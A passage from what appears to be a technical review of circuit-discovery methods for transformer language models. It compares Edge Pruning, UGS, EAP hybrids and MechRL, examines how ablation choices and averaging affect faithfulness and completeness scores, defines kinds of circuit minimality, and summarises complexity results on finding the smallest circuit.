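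On the same task, an Edge Pruning circuit with about 400 edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit 2.65 times its size. Edge Pruning was also considerably more faithful on Greater-Than. On two simpler tasks, IOI with a single sentence template and choosing between "he" and "she", it was only competitive at low sparsity but slightly better at high sparsity. It also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from written programs.

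The largest test in 2024 was on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", either from an instruction or after three worked examples. Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges for the instruction and one of 1,464 for the worked examples, both under 0.04% of the total. Accuracy fell from 82% for the full model to 79.25% for the circuit with the instruction, and from 89.25% to 87.25% with the worked examples. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which on their own reached 72.5% with the instruction and 68.25% with the worked examples.

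Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. The researchers found a circuit of this size hard to interpret. None of these experiments used attribution scores, but Bhaskar and colleagues suggested that a quick method such as EAP could precede Edge Pruning.

### Sampling whole circuits

Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also learns from circuits in which many edges are missing, but it defines the value of an edge more directly. Each edge $e$ has a probability $\theta_e$ of being in the circuit. With $L(C)$ for the loss of a circuit $C$ plus a penalty on its size, the method minimises the average of $L$ over circuits drawn with these probabilities. The derivative is

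$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_e} = \mathbb{E}_{C \sim \theta} \big[ L(C \cup \{e\}) - L(C \setminus \{e\}) \big],$$

the average difference that the edge makes across those circuits. An isolated effect is the same difference measured in only one circuit, the full model. In the toy network, $u \to x$ is worth 5 with $w \to x$ present and 4 without it, so if $w \to x$ is in half of the sampled circuits, $u \to x$ is worth 4.5 on average.

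Measuring this difference separately for each edge would take two forward passes per edge for every circuit. UGS instead gives some edges a random blend of their clean and corrupted values and uses the gradient with respect to the blend. Averaged over all blends from 0 to 1, this gradient equals the difference between the two ends, so the estimate for a single edge is correct on average. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the blended edges, but these edges can interfere with one another.

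To limit the interference, UGS blends an edge with probability $\theta_e(1-\theta_e)$. An edge with $\theta_e = 0.8$ is blended 16% of the time, fully present 72% of the time and absent 12% of the time. At $\theta_e = 0.99$, it is blended only about 1% of the time, so the sampled models become more like ordinary circuits as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. UGS also beat EAP and a mask-learning method much like Edge Pruning at every circuit size, on both IOI and Greater-Than. These results can't be compared directly with those of Bhaskar and colleagues, who corrupted the prompts differently.

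UGS doesn't use EAP scores and takes far more compute. Li and Janson trained for 10,000 batches, each usually with five prompts and 12 sampled circuits per prompt. That amounts to 600,000 forward and backward passes on single prompts.

### EAP as a filter or a starting point

By 2025, researchers were combining EAP with learned masks. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* first removes edges with EAP at a lenient threshold, then runs Edge Pruning on the remaining edges, initializing its masks from the EAP scores. The results for IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity (2,000 edges), were as follows.

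| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

Filtering edges with EAP before running Edge Pruning cut the runtime by 46% with almost no loss of faithfulness. The hybrid also kept the S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, some of which EAP drops when used alone to find a very small circuit. Their EAP scores are low but not zero, so they pass a loose filter, and Edge Pruning can then detect how much the Name Movers depend on them. The evidence comes from one task and one model, and the researchers did not tune the threshold for keeping edges.

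Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, used EAP-IG scores only as a starting point for Edge Pruning. They ranked the edges within each layer by the size of their scores, converted the ranks into initial probabilities of keeping each edge, and ran Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps, a third of the original number. Low-ranked edges start with a low probability, but training can still recover an edge that EAP-IG underrated.

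Mask values lie between 0 and 1, so they don't indicate whether an edge helps or hurts. Mondorf and colleagues took the signs either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of a metric with respect to the mask, whichever worked better on validation data.

They also averaged the scores of three methods: EAP, EAP-IG with interpolated inputs, and EAP-IG with interpolated activations. Each score estimates the effect of a single edge in isolation, so averaging them does not test any edges together. Averaging works better than taking the highest or lowest of the three scores, and it requires no model passes beyond those the three methods already use.

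Averaging all four sets of scores, including those from the warm-started Edge Pruning, gave the best results. On the shared benchmark, this raised the average area under the faithfulness curve from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, but left the average distance from the full model's behaviour at 0.03. Averaging therefore produced circuits that perform the task better but do not match the model more closely. The output is a ranking that the benchmark evaluates at many circuit sizes, so there is no single size to report. Mondorf and colleagues did not report runtimes, but they searched for good learning rates and sparsity targets separately for each model and task, which adds to the compute.

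### MechRL: one policy for many behaviours

All of these methods start again for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one policy, a neural network that decides which edges to remove, on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. The behaviours were four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring.

The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one node, or stops. When it removes several edges, it picks them one at a time and rescores the rest after each pick, so it can learn not to remove both edges of a backup pair. One forward pass then measures the faithfulness $f$, here defined as 1 minus the KL divergence divided by its value with every edge removed. The reward is the change in

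$$\Phi = \left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - 5 \max(0, \tau - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left and $\tau$ is the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidates together. Removing 30 edges earns 0.01. If that takes $f$ from $\tau$ to 0.01 below it, the penalty is 0.05, so the cut is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.002 in faithfulness.

Khadka compared the policy with ACDC and with greedy selection from EAP-IG scores, looking for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The table gives each circuit's number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets. The policy had already trained on the first two behaviours and was briefly trained further for the others.

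| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| "He" or "she" | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Opposite of a true statement | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

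On eight of the ten behaviours tested, ACDC found the smallest circuit that reached 0.9. The exceptions were capitals, where it never reached 0.9, and acronyms, where it needed 103 edges and EAP-IG needed 100. The comparison somewhat disadvantages MechRL, because its reward penalises any fall below $\tau$, which is often well above 0.9. MechRL usually ended with a more faithful circuit. EAP-IG's scores were enough to find small circuits for the simplest behaviours, but not for those that depend on many parts of the model.

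Using the trained policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. Those passes cover repeated attempts, and Khadka keeps the most faithful one, so the policy still performs a search for each behaviour. Training it took about 600,000 passes. ACDC averages roughly 8,300 passes per behaviour, so the policy would have to process about 100 behaviours before it saved any compute. With the extra training, which takes another 40,000 passes per behaviour, it would never save any.

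Without extra training, the policy's results on new behaviours varied. For choosing between "he" and "she", it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997, but on a simple syllogism it needed 1,175 edges to reach 0.826. Extra training cut the syllogism circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.920. A policy trained from scratch on one behaviour for more than twice as long usually kept more edges, typically 1.65 times as many, so some skill at pruning carries over.

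The policy also departs from EAP-IG's ranking. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one built from the same number of top-ranked edges. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked too low to appear in that comparison circuit, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine behaviours. But the policy can only choose from the top 3,000 edges. Khadka had to leave out induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit required about 16,000 of EAP-IG's top-ranked edges, too many for the policy to search.

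## Testing whether a circuit is faithful

All of these methods produce a circuit that somebody then has to test, usually by corrupting every edge outside it and measuring how close the metric stays to its full-model value. The resulting faithfulness score depends on the circuit and also on how the researcher runs the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

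- the size of the units, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to put in their place
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

A comparison of seven published studies found that no two matched on all six choices. Researchers also choose a metric and a way of averaging it.

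### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose a head outputs 5 + 2 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 5 − 2 when the second name is. Later nodes use the constant 5 as a sign that a name comes next. On a clean prompt where the first name is right, the output is 7, and a researcher could replace it with any of the following.

| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example |
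|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Output on the paired corrupted prompt | 5, if that prompt favours neither name |
| Mean | Average output over a set of prompts | 5 |
| Resample | Output on another prompt from the same task | 7 or 3 |
| Zero | Zero | 0 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Found by training |

Corrupted and mean values keep the constant 5 and remove only the information about which name is right. Zero ablation also removes the 5, which can disrupt later nodes that aren't involved in choosing the name. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so disruptive that a circuit had to keep more components to perform well.

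Replacing 7 with 3 does more than remove information, because later nodes then receive evidence for the wrong name. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the original information. To reduce spoofing, they introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x)) \big],$$

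where $M_a$ is the model with that output fixed at $a$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss relative to the intact model. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better. A random replacement gives an average of the losses from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any further loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, the optimal loss was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation.

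The differences were also large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best 1,000-edge IOI circuit under each type of ablation. The KL divergence was about 1.5 times as high with corrupted values as with optimal ablation, 2.6 times as high with mean values and 8.3 times as high with resampled ones. Corrupted values do relatively well partly because the paired prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so the ablated components still carry some information about the clean prompt.

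Optimal ablation also made the circuits found by hand look much better. On IOI, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the manual one had divergences 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the older tests penalise manual circuits for spoofing. But the fitted constants can supply anything that is the same on every prompt, such as a general preference for names, so a high score doesn't mean that the circuit produces that part of the behaviour.

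### Where to ablate, and in which direction

A test can start from either prompt and can replace either the circuit or its complement, which is everything outside it.

| Starting prompt | Part replaced | New values | Result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complement | Corrupted | Behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean | Behaviour returns |
| Clean | Circuit | Corrupted | Behaviour disappears |
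| Corrupted | Complement | Clean | Behaviour stays absent |

The first two tests both measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but the second is less strict. When a researcher restores the clean outputs of the circuit's nodes in a corrupted run, the clean signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting all of those edges prevents this.

Ablating nodes is a looser test than ablating edges. If a circuit contains two heads but not the edge between them, ablating nodes leaves that edge intact. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend testing a circuit as it was proposed, by ablating edges if it is a set of edges and treating token positions separately if it specifies them.

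### Retesting three published circuits

Miller and colleagues retested the circuits that researchers had found manually for IOI, Docstring and Sports Players. In Sports Players, Pythia 2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They kept each circuit's components fixed and varied the test.

Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had replaced nodes outside the circuit with mean values, treating each token position separately. They computed the means over prompts with three unrelated names, using about seven prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the score changed with almost every detail:

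- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially.
- Using corrupted values instead of means lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating every position, including those the circuit uses, lowered it.
- Computing the means over more prompts raised it steadily.
- Sentences that named the two people in one order scored higher than those with the other order.

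The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit, edge ablation with positions treated separately, had a median score well above 100%. This is surprising, since edge ablation corrupts more connections than node ablation. One possible reason is that the extra ablations weaken heads that make the right answer less likely.

The Docstring circuit did much better in edge-level tests that used mean values than in those that used corrupted values. It did worse when the test kept only the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that the model performs important computation at other positions.

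On Sports Players, the accuracy that indicates failure depends on the type of ablation. With mean values throughout the model, accuracy was about a third, the same as guessing. With corrupted values throughout, it was 0%, because the athlete in the corrupted prompt always plays a different sport. The circuit's accuracy was also 0% with corrupted values, but much higher with mean values. Its discoverers were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute them.

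### How the ablation partly defines the task

These results don't show which test is right, so Miller and colleagues turned to two small Tracr transformers, whose programs are known. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries information that the head uses only to tell positions apart. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt preserves this information. Zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the edge when tested with zero ablation but not with corrupted values.

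Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods that rely on corrupted values against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues instead used the corrupted-value circuit as the reference and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three then recovered the reference circuit perfectly on both programs. They conclude that a best circuit is defined only for a given set of prompts, ablation and metric. For IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation suits one who takes that behavior as given and wants to know how the model selects the name.

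Later researchers have mostly responded by choosing one test and reporting which one they used. Mueller and colleagues assign a fixed set of corrupted prompts to every example in their benchmark, since they agree that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For instance, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead measures the effect of the same set of heads under three tests, removal and patching in each direction, without assuming that one circuit is right for all three.

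A fixed test makes scores comparable, but it favours methods that use the same ablation. Mueller and colleagues used corrupted values to test EAP circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 when EAP had also used corrupted values, compared with 0.29 for mean values and 0.30 for optimal constants. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where they could check the edges directly, corrupted values did slightly worse, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for mean values and 0.77 for optimal constants.

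*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports cases in which mean ablation and corrupted values gave different results, although Hanna and colleagues had expected mean ablation to give results similar to theirs with corrupted values. Its method trains a model further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and tests every circuit with corrupted values. Under mean ablation, the Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still had an accuracy of 0.92. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive to the type of ablation when they left out a comparable share of the edges. Those that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the graph. The measured faithfulness of the smallest circuits, which are the easiest to interpret, may therefore depend most on the choice of ablation.

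Researchers also disagree about which ablation gives the most informative circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained with most of their weights at zero. Good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits were less complete and less satisfying to interpret, so the researchers chose mean ablation. They had less success with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each activation with one from another input, chosen so that the output should stay the same if the proposed explanation is right.

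### Scores above 1

A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. Suppose the corrupted model's logit difference is 0. In the full model, three heads add 3.0, 1.0 and 1.0 to it and a fourth subtracts 1.0, for a total of 4.0.

| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 3.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
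| 3.0, 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The second circuit outperforms the model. The third leaves out half of the heads but still gets a perfect score, because the effects of leaving them out cancel each other.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentence openings with two possible readings, such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". Their circuit for this type of sentence in Pythia 70M had 65 sparse autoencoder features and a faithfulness score of 3.48. They think it lacked many features that support the reading the rest of the circuit opposes. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved towards 1, although slowly and with reversals. A circuit for another type of sentence scored only 0.20. They did not claim to have found the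 whole mechanism in either case, and they confirmed the roles of individual features by changing their activations directly.

A faithfulness score above 1 is welcome if the goal is to find components that help with the task, but it is a fault if the goal is to describe the whole mechanism. Mueller and colleagues therefore use a separate measure for each goal.

### Averages and individual prompts

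A circuit that scores 1.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another has an average score of 1.0, although it matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues found such variation in the IOI circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

Such extreme scores can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a score of $2.0/2.25 \approx 0.89$. Computing a score for each prompt first gives 0.75 and 2.00, which average 1.38. If the model's second logit difference were 0.005, the score for that prompt would be 200, or 20,000%. On the IOI circuit, too, averaging the per-prompt scores gave a substantially higher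 result. Hanna and Mueller also averaged per-prompt scores, so a few prompts with small denominators may have contributed to their 3.48.

Researchers can avoid the division by measuring the KL divergence on each prompt and examining the worst cases, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the human-found circuits for three tasks, each on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, first with the original pairing and then with any clean prompt matched to any corrupted one.

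| Circuit | Mean, original pairs | Mean, mixed pairs | 99th percentile, mixed pairs | Worst mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Mixing the pairs made every circuit much less faithful on average. In the original IOI pairs, both prompts mention the same place and object, but in the mixed pairs these can differ. The researchers consider this fair because Wang and colleagues' explanation of the circuit does not involve the place or the object. But mixing the pairs also removes more information, which makes the task harder than the one the circuit was found for. The original pairs therefore give stronger evidence of hidden failures. The worst original IOI pair had a divergence of nearly 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

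The failures occurred on ordinary sentences. In the worst mixed pair, Sean gives a basketball to somebody after going to a house with Tiffany. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so gender may be a better explanation. The Greater-Than circuit was more robust, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

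A researcher can estimate how bad the rare cases are with far fewer than a million pairs. With 1,282 independent samples, the 96th percentile of the measured divergences has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. The researcher can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the circuit's divergence exceeds the measured value on no more than about one prompt in twenty. This limit doesn't cover kinds of sentences that are missing from the dataset.

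### Why overlap is a poor substitute

Counting how many components a new circuit shares with a trusted circuit for the same task can't replace these tests, because a circuit can contain most of the trusted circuit's nodes and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the human-found IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

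Overlap weights every component equally, but losing a single essential edge can break a circuit. The edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP is often essential, as it was on subject–verb agreement. The manually identified IOI circuit includes only attention heads, and its discoverers left all the MLPs running when they tested it, so a new circuit can match it closely and still lack the MLP connections that the heads depend on.

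Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across tasks. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They measured overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number in either. They then ran each circuit on the other's task and divided its faithfulness there by that of the task's own circuit.

The circuits for Capital–Country and Hypernymy had an overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit reached 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. No symmetric measure of overlap could predict both results. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks. By contrast, the circuits for two variants of Greater-Than, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a similar overlap of 0.64 and transferred well in both directions.

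Across all task pairs, node overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with transferred faithfulness. Much of that correlation comes from pairs that share almost none or almost all of their nodes, where transferred faithfulness is easy to predict. Hanna and colleagues also tried an asymmetric measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. This measure reflected the broad reach of the Hypernymy circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

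### Completeness

A faithful circuit can also leave out components that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. $C_1$ alone has a faithfulness of 1, but an explanation that includes only $C_1$ omits half of the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues therefore require a circuit $C$ to keep behaving like the full model $M$ when both suffer the same damage. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score

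$$\big| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \big|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of components in $C$. In the example, removing $K = C_1$ leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still has $C_2$. The score is $|0 - 4| = 4$, which exposes the omission.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They removed random sets of heads, then whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers, and both gave small scores. They then searched greedily for the most damaging sets and found one with a score of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The high score shows that the circuit is incomplete, but the test does not identify what is missing.

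"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. By this measure, the simpler circuit was more faithful, even though it was less complete. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily revealed its omissions, although the greedy search found equally large failures in both circuits.

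Searching over subsets is slow, so researchers now often test only the case $K = C$. They ablate the entire circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still perform the task. Arora and colleagues normalise the result so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness here measures how much of the behaviour survives the ablation, so a lower score is better.

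*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both measures for 16 story prompts, using circuits of 20 neurons. Fourteen circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 reduced the probability of the right word to a fifth or less when ablated. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability intact, evidently because the model had other routes to the same word.

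Some studies add random circuits as a control. In *Circuit Condensation*, removing the circuit for IOI lowered the median accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. A small circuit can pass this test easily, because a few random edges are unlikely even to connect the input to the output.

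None of these completeness tests would detect the missing heads in the earlier four-head example. The circuit includes the heads that contribute 3.0 and 1.0, but omits one head that adds 1.0 and another that subtracts 1.0. If the effects are additive, the omitted pair contributes zero whichever of the circuit's own heads a researcher removes, so the incompleteness score is zero for every $K$. Ablating the whole circuit also leaves a logit difference of zero, as it would for a complete circuit. To find the omission, a researcher would have to ablate the two omitted heads separately or find prompts on which their effects do not cancel.

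## What makes a circuit minimal

Researchers test a circuit for minimality to find out whether it contains anything unnecessary, and for completeness to find out whether anything is missing. "Minimal" has several meanings, and each depends on a faithfulness test that fixes the prompts, the metric, the ablation and how far the circuit's result may differ from the full model's. If the test is loose enough, even a circuit with no components passes. Hadad and colleagues once obtained an empty circuit this way and left it out of their results.

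### Four definitions

Suppose a network has six components whose contributions to the metric add up.

| Component | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The contributions of the full network's components total 1.1. Removing a component sets its contribution to zero, and a circuit counts as faithful if its total lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Under this test, the four definitions that Hadad and colleagues use pick out different circuits.

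| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one component whose removal breaks it | A, B, C, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | A |

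The circuit A, B, C has a total of 1. Removing A leaves 0, removing B leaves 0.5 and removing C leaves 1.5. All three totals fail the test, so the circuit is locally minimal. But it is not subset-minimal, because removing B and C together leaves 1, which passes. The circuit B, D is subset-minimal because neither component passes alone, but it is not the smallest circuit, since A passes by itself.

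Whether B and C are superfluous also depends on the circuit's purpose. If the model uses both, leaving them out gives a smaller circuit but an incomplete explanation. Minimality also depends on the type of test. If the test required only a total of at least 0.8, the circuit would still pass without C, so A, B, C would no longer be locally minimal.

Papers often call a circuit minimal without saying which definition they mean. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) studies a transformer that generates mathematical formulas, and calls a circuit minimal if removing any one component lowers performance by a set amount, which is close to local minimality. Its circuits for producing a sine function had 52 to 69 heads and MLPs, depending on the replacement values and the metric.

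### What each search can guarantee

Keeping the $n$ edges with the highest EAP scores does not test faithfulness, so it guarantees none of these properties. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting each edge alone, whereas minimality depends on the effect of corrupting an edge when everything outside the circuit is also corrupted.

More accurate scores would not solve this. Suppose four components have exact scores of 0.6, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, their effects add up perfectly, and the total must again lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Adding the components in order of absolute size gives totals of 0.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.0. This method therefore includes all four, although the last two alone would be enough.

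To guarantee anything about minimality, a researcher has to test circuits as well as rank their components. A binary search along the ranking gives a quasi-minimal circuit. Greedy removal starts with the full network and removes each component in turn if the rest still passes the test. One pass may leave an unnecessary component. Suppose three components contribute −0.15, 0.25 and 1, and are tested in that order. Greedy removal keeps the first, because removing it would raise the total from 1.10 to 1.25, which fails the test. It then removes the second, because the remaining total of 0.85 passes. The first component is now unnecessary, but only another pass would remove it.

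Repeating the passes until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit, which can still be far from the smallest. In the six-component network, greedy removal discards F and keeps the other five components, because removing any one of them shifts the total by at least 0.5. Further passes remove nothing else, although A alone would meet the criterion.

Greedy removal gives a stronger guarantee if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One pass then produces a subset-minimal circuit, which contains no smaller faithful circuit. If the final circuit did contain a smaller faithful circuit $S$, it would also have a component outside $S$. When the search tested removing that component, the remaining circuit still contained all of $S$, so it was faithful by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed the component, which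 contradicts its presence in the final circuit.

The table applies these results to the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

| Search | Faithfulness tests | Guarantee | Guarantee with a monotonic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top $n$ by score | 0 | None | None |
| Binary search along a ranking | About 15 | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | 32,491 | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way | Subset-minimal |
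| Repeated greedy passes | Up to 528 million | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal |
| Every subgraph | $2^{32{,}491}$ | Cardinally minimal | Cardinally minimal |

The usual faithfulness tests are not monotonic. In the example, A passes alone but fails when B is added. ACDC resembles one greedy pass, but it limits the increase in divergence at each step instead of the total, so even the guarantee for one pass does not directly apply to it.

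### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can find the smallest circuit in every network in polynomial time, even if it avoids trying every subgraph. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a component.

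| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that matches the network's output on one given input, with all other neurons set to zero | NP-complete |
| Find such a circuit that is also subset-minimal | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that matches the network on every possible input | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find at most $k$ neurons that keep the output for input $y$ when all the others take their values from any input in a given set | NP-complete |
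| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size for one input, and a neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size for one input | Open |

Proposed answers to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but the problem is as hard as any other with that property. Requiring a match on every input probably makes the problem harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a disagreement on all of them. The version in which the neurons take values from other inputs is closest to the circuit tests for EAP, which also use patched values instead of zeros.

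The problem remains hard even when the search is limited to small circuits in shallow networks. Under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can confine the explosive growth in running time to quantities such as the network's depth and the circuit's size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or that can get as close to it as the user likes. These results alone do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within, say, a factor of ten of the smallest size.

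These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to search, but not that GPT-2 small is one of them. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The NP-complete problems can also be translated into satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true. Programs for satisfiability often succeed on large instances, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

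The problems Adolfi and colleagues study require a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly. Researchers would usually accept a small difference, but the paper leaves that relaxation to future work. The problems also count neurons rather than edges between attention heads, so the results apply most directly to searches for circuits of individual neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons.

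Quasi-minimal circuits are comparatively easy to find, which helps explain why simple searches can produce interesting results. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding them but, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the hard problems. A quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary parts, and which ones depends on the search order. Gradient scores such as EAP's can supply a good order and so lead to a smaller circuit, but the guarantee of quasi-minimality comes from the tests.

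### Proofs for small networks

An ordinary faithfulness test covers only the inputs and replacement values that the researcher tries. Hadad and colleagues used neural network verification, which proves statements about every input in a continuous region, to obtain guarantees of two kinds:

- **Input robustness:** for every image within a small distance of the given ones, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most a tolerance $\delta$. The components outside the circuit are fixed at zero.
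- **Patching robustness:** on the given images, the output stays within $\delta$ of the network's whatever values the outside components take, provided that some image in a small region around the given one produces those values.

To prove input robustness, researchers join the full network and the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. A verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs over the whole input region. Greedy removal discards a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

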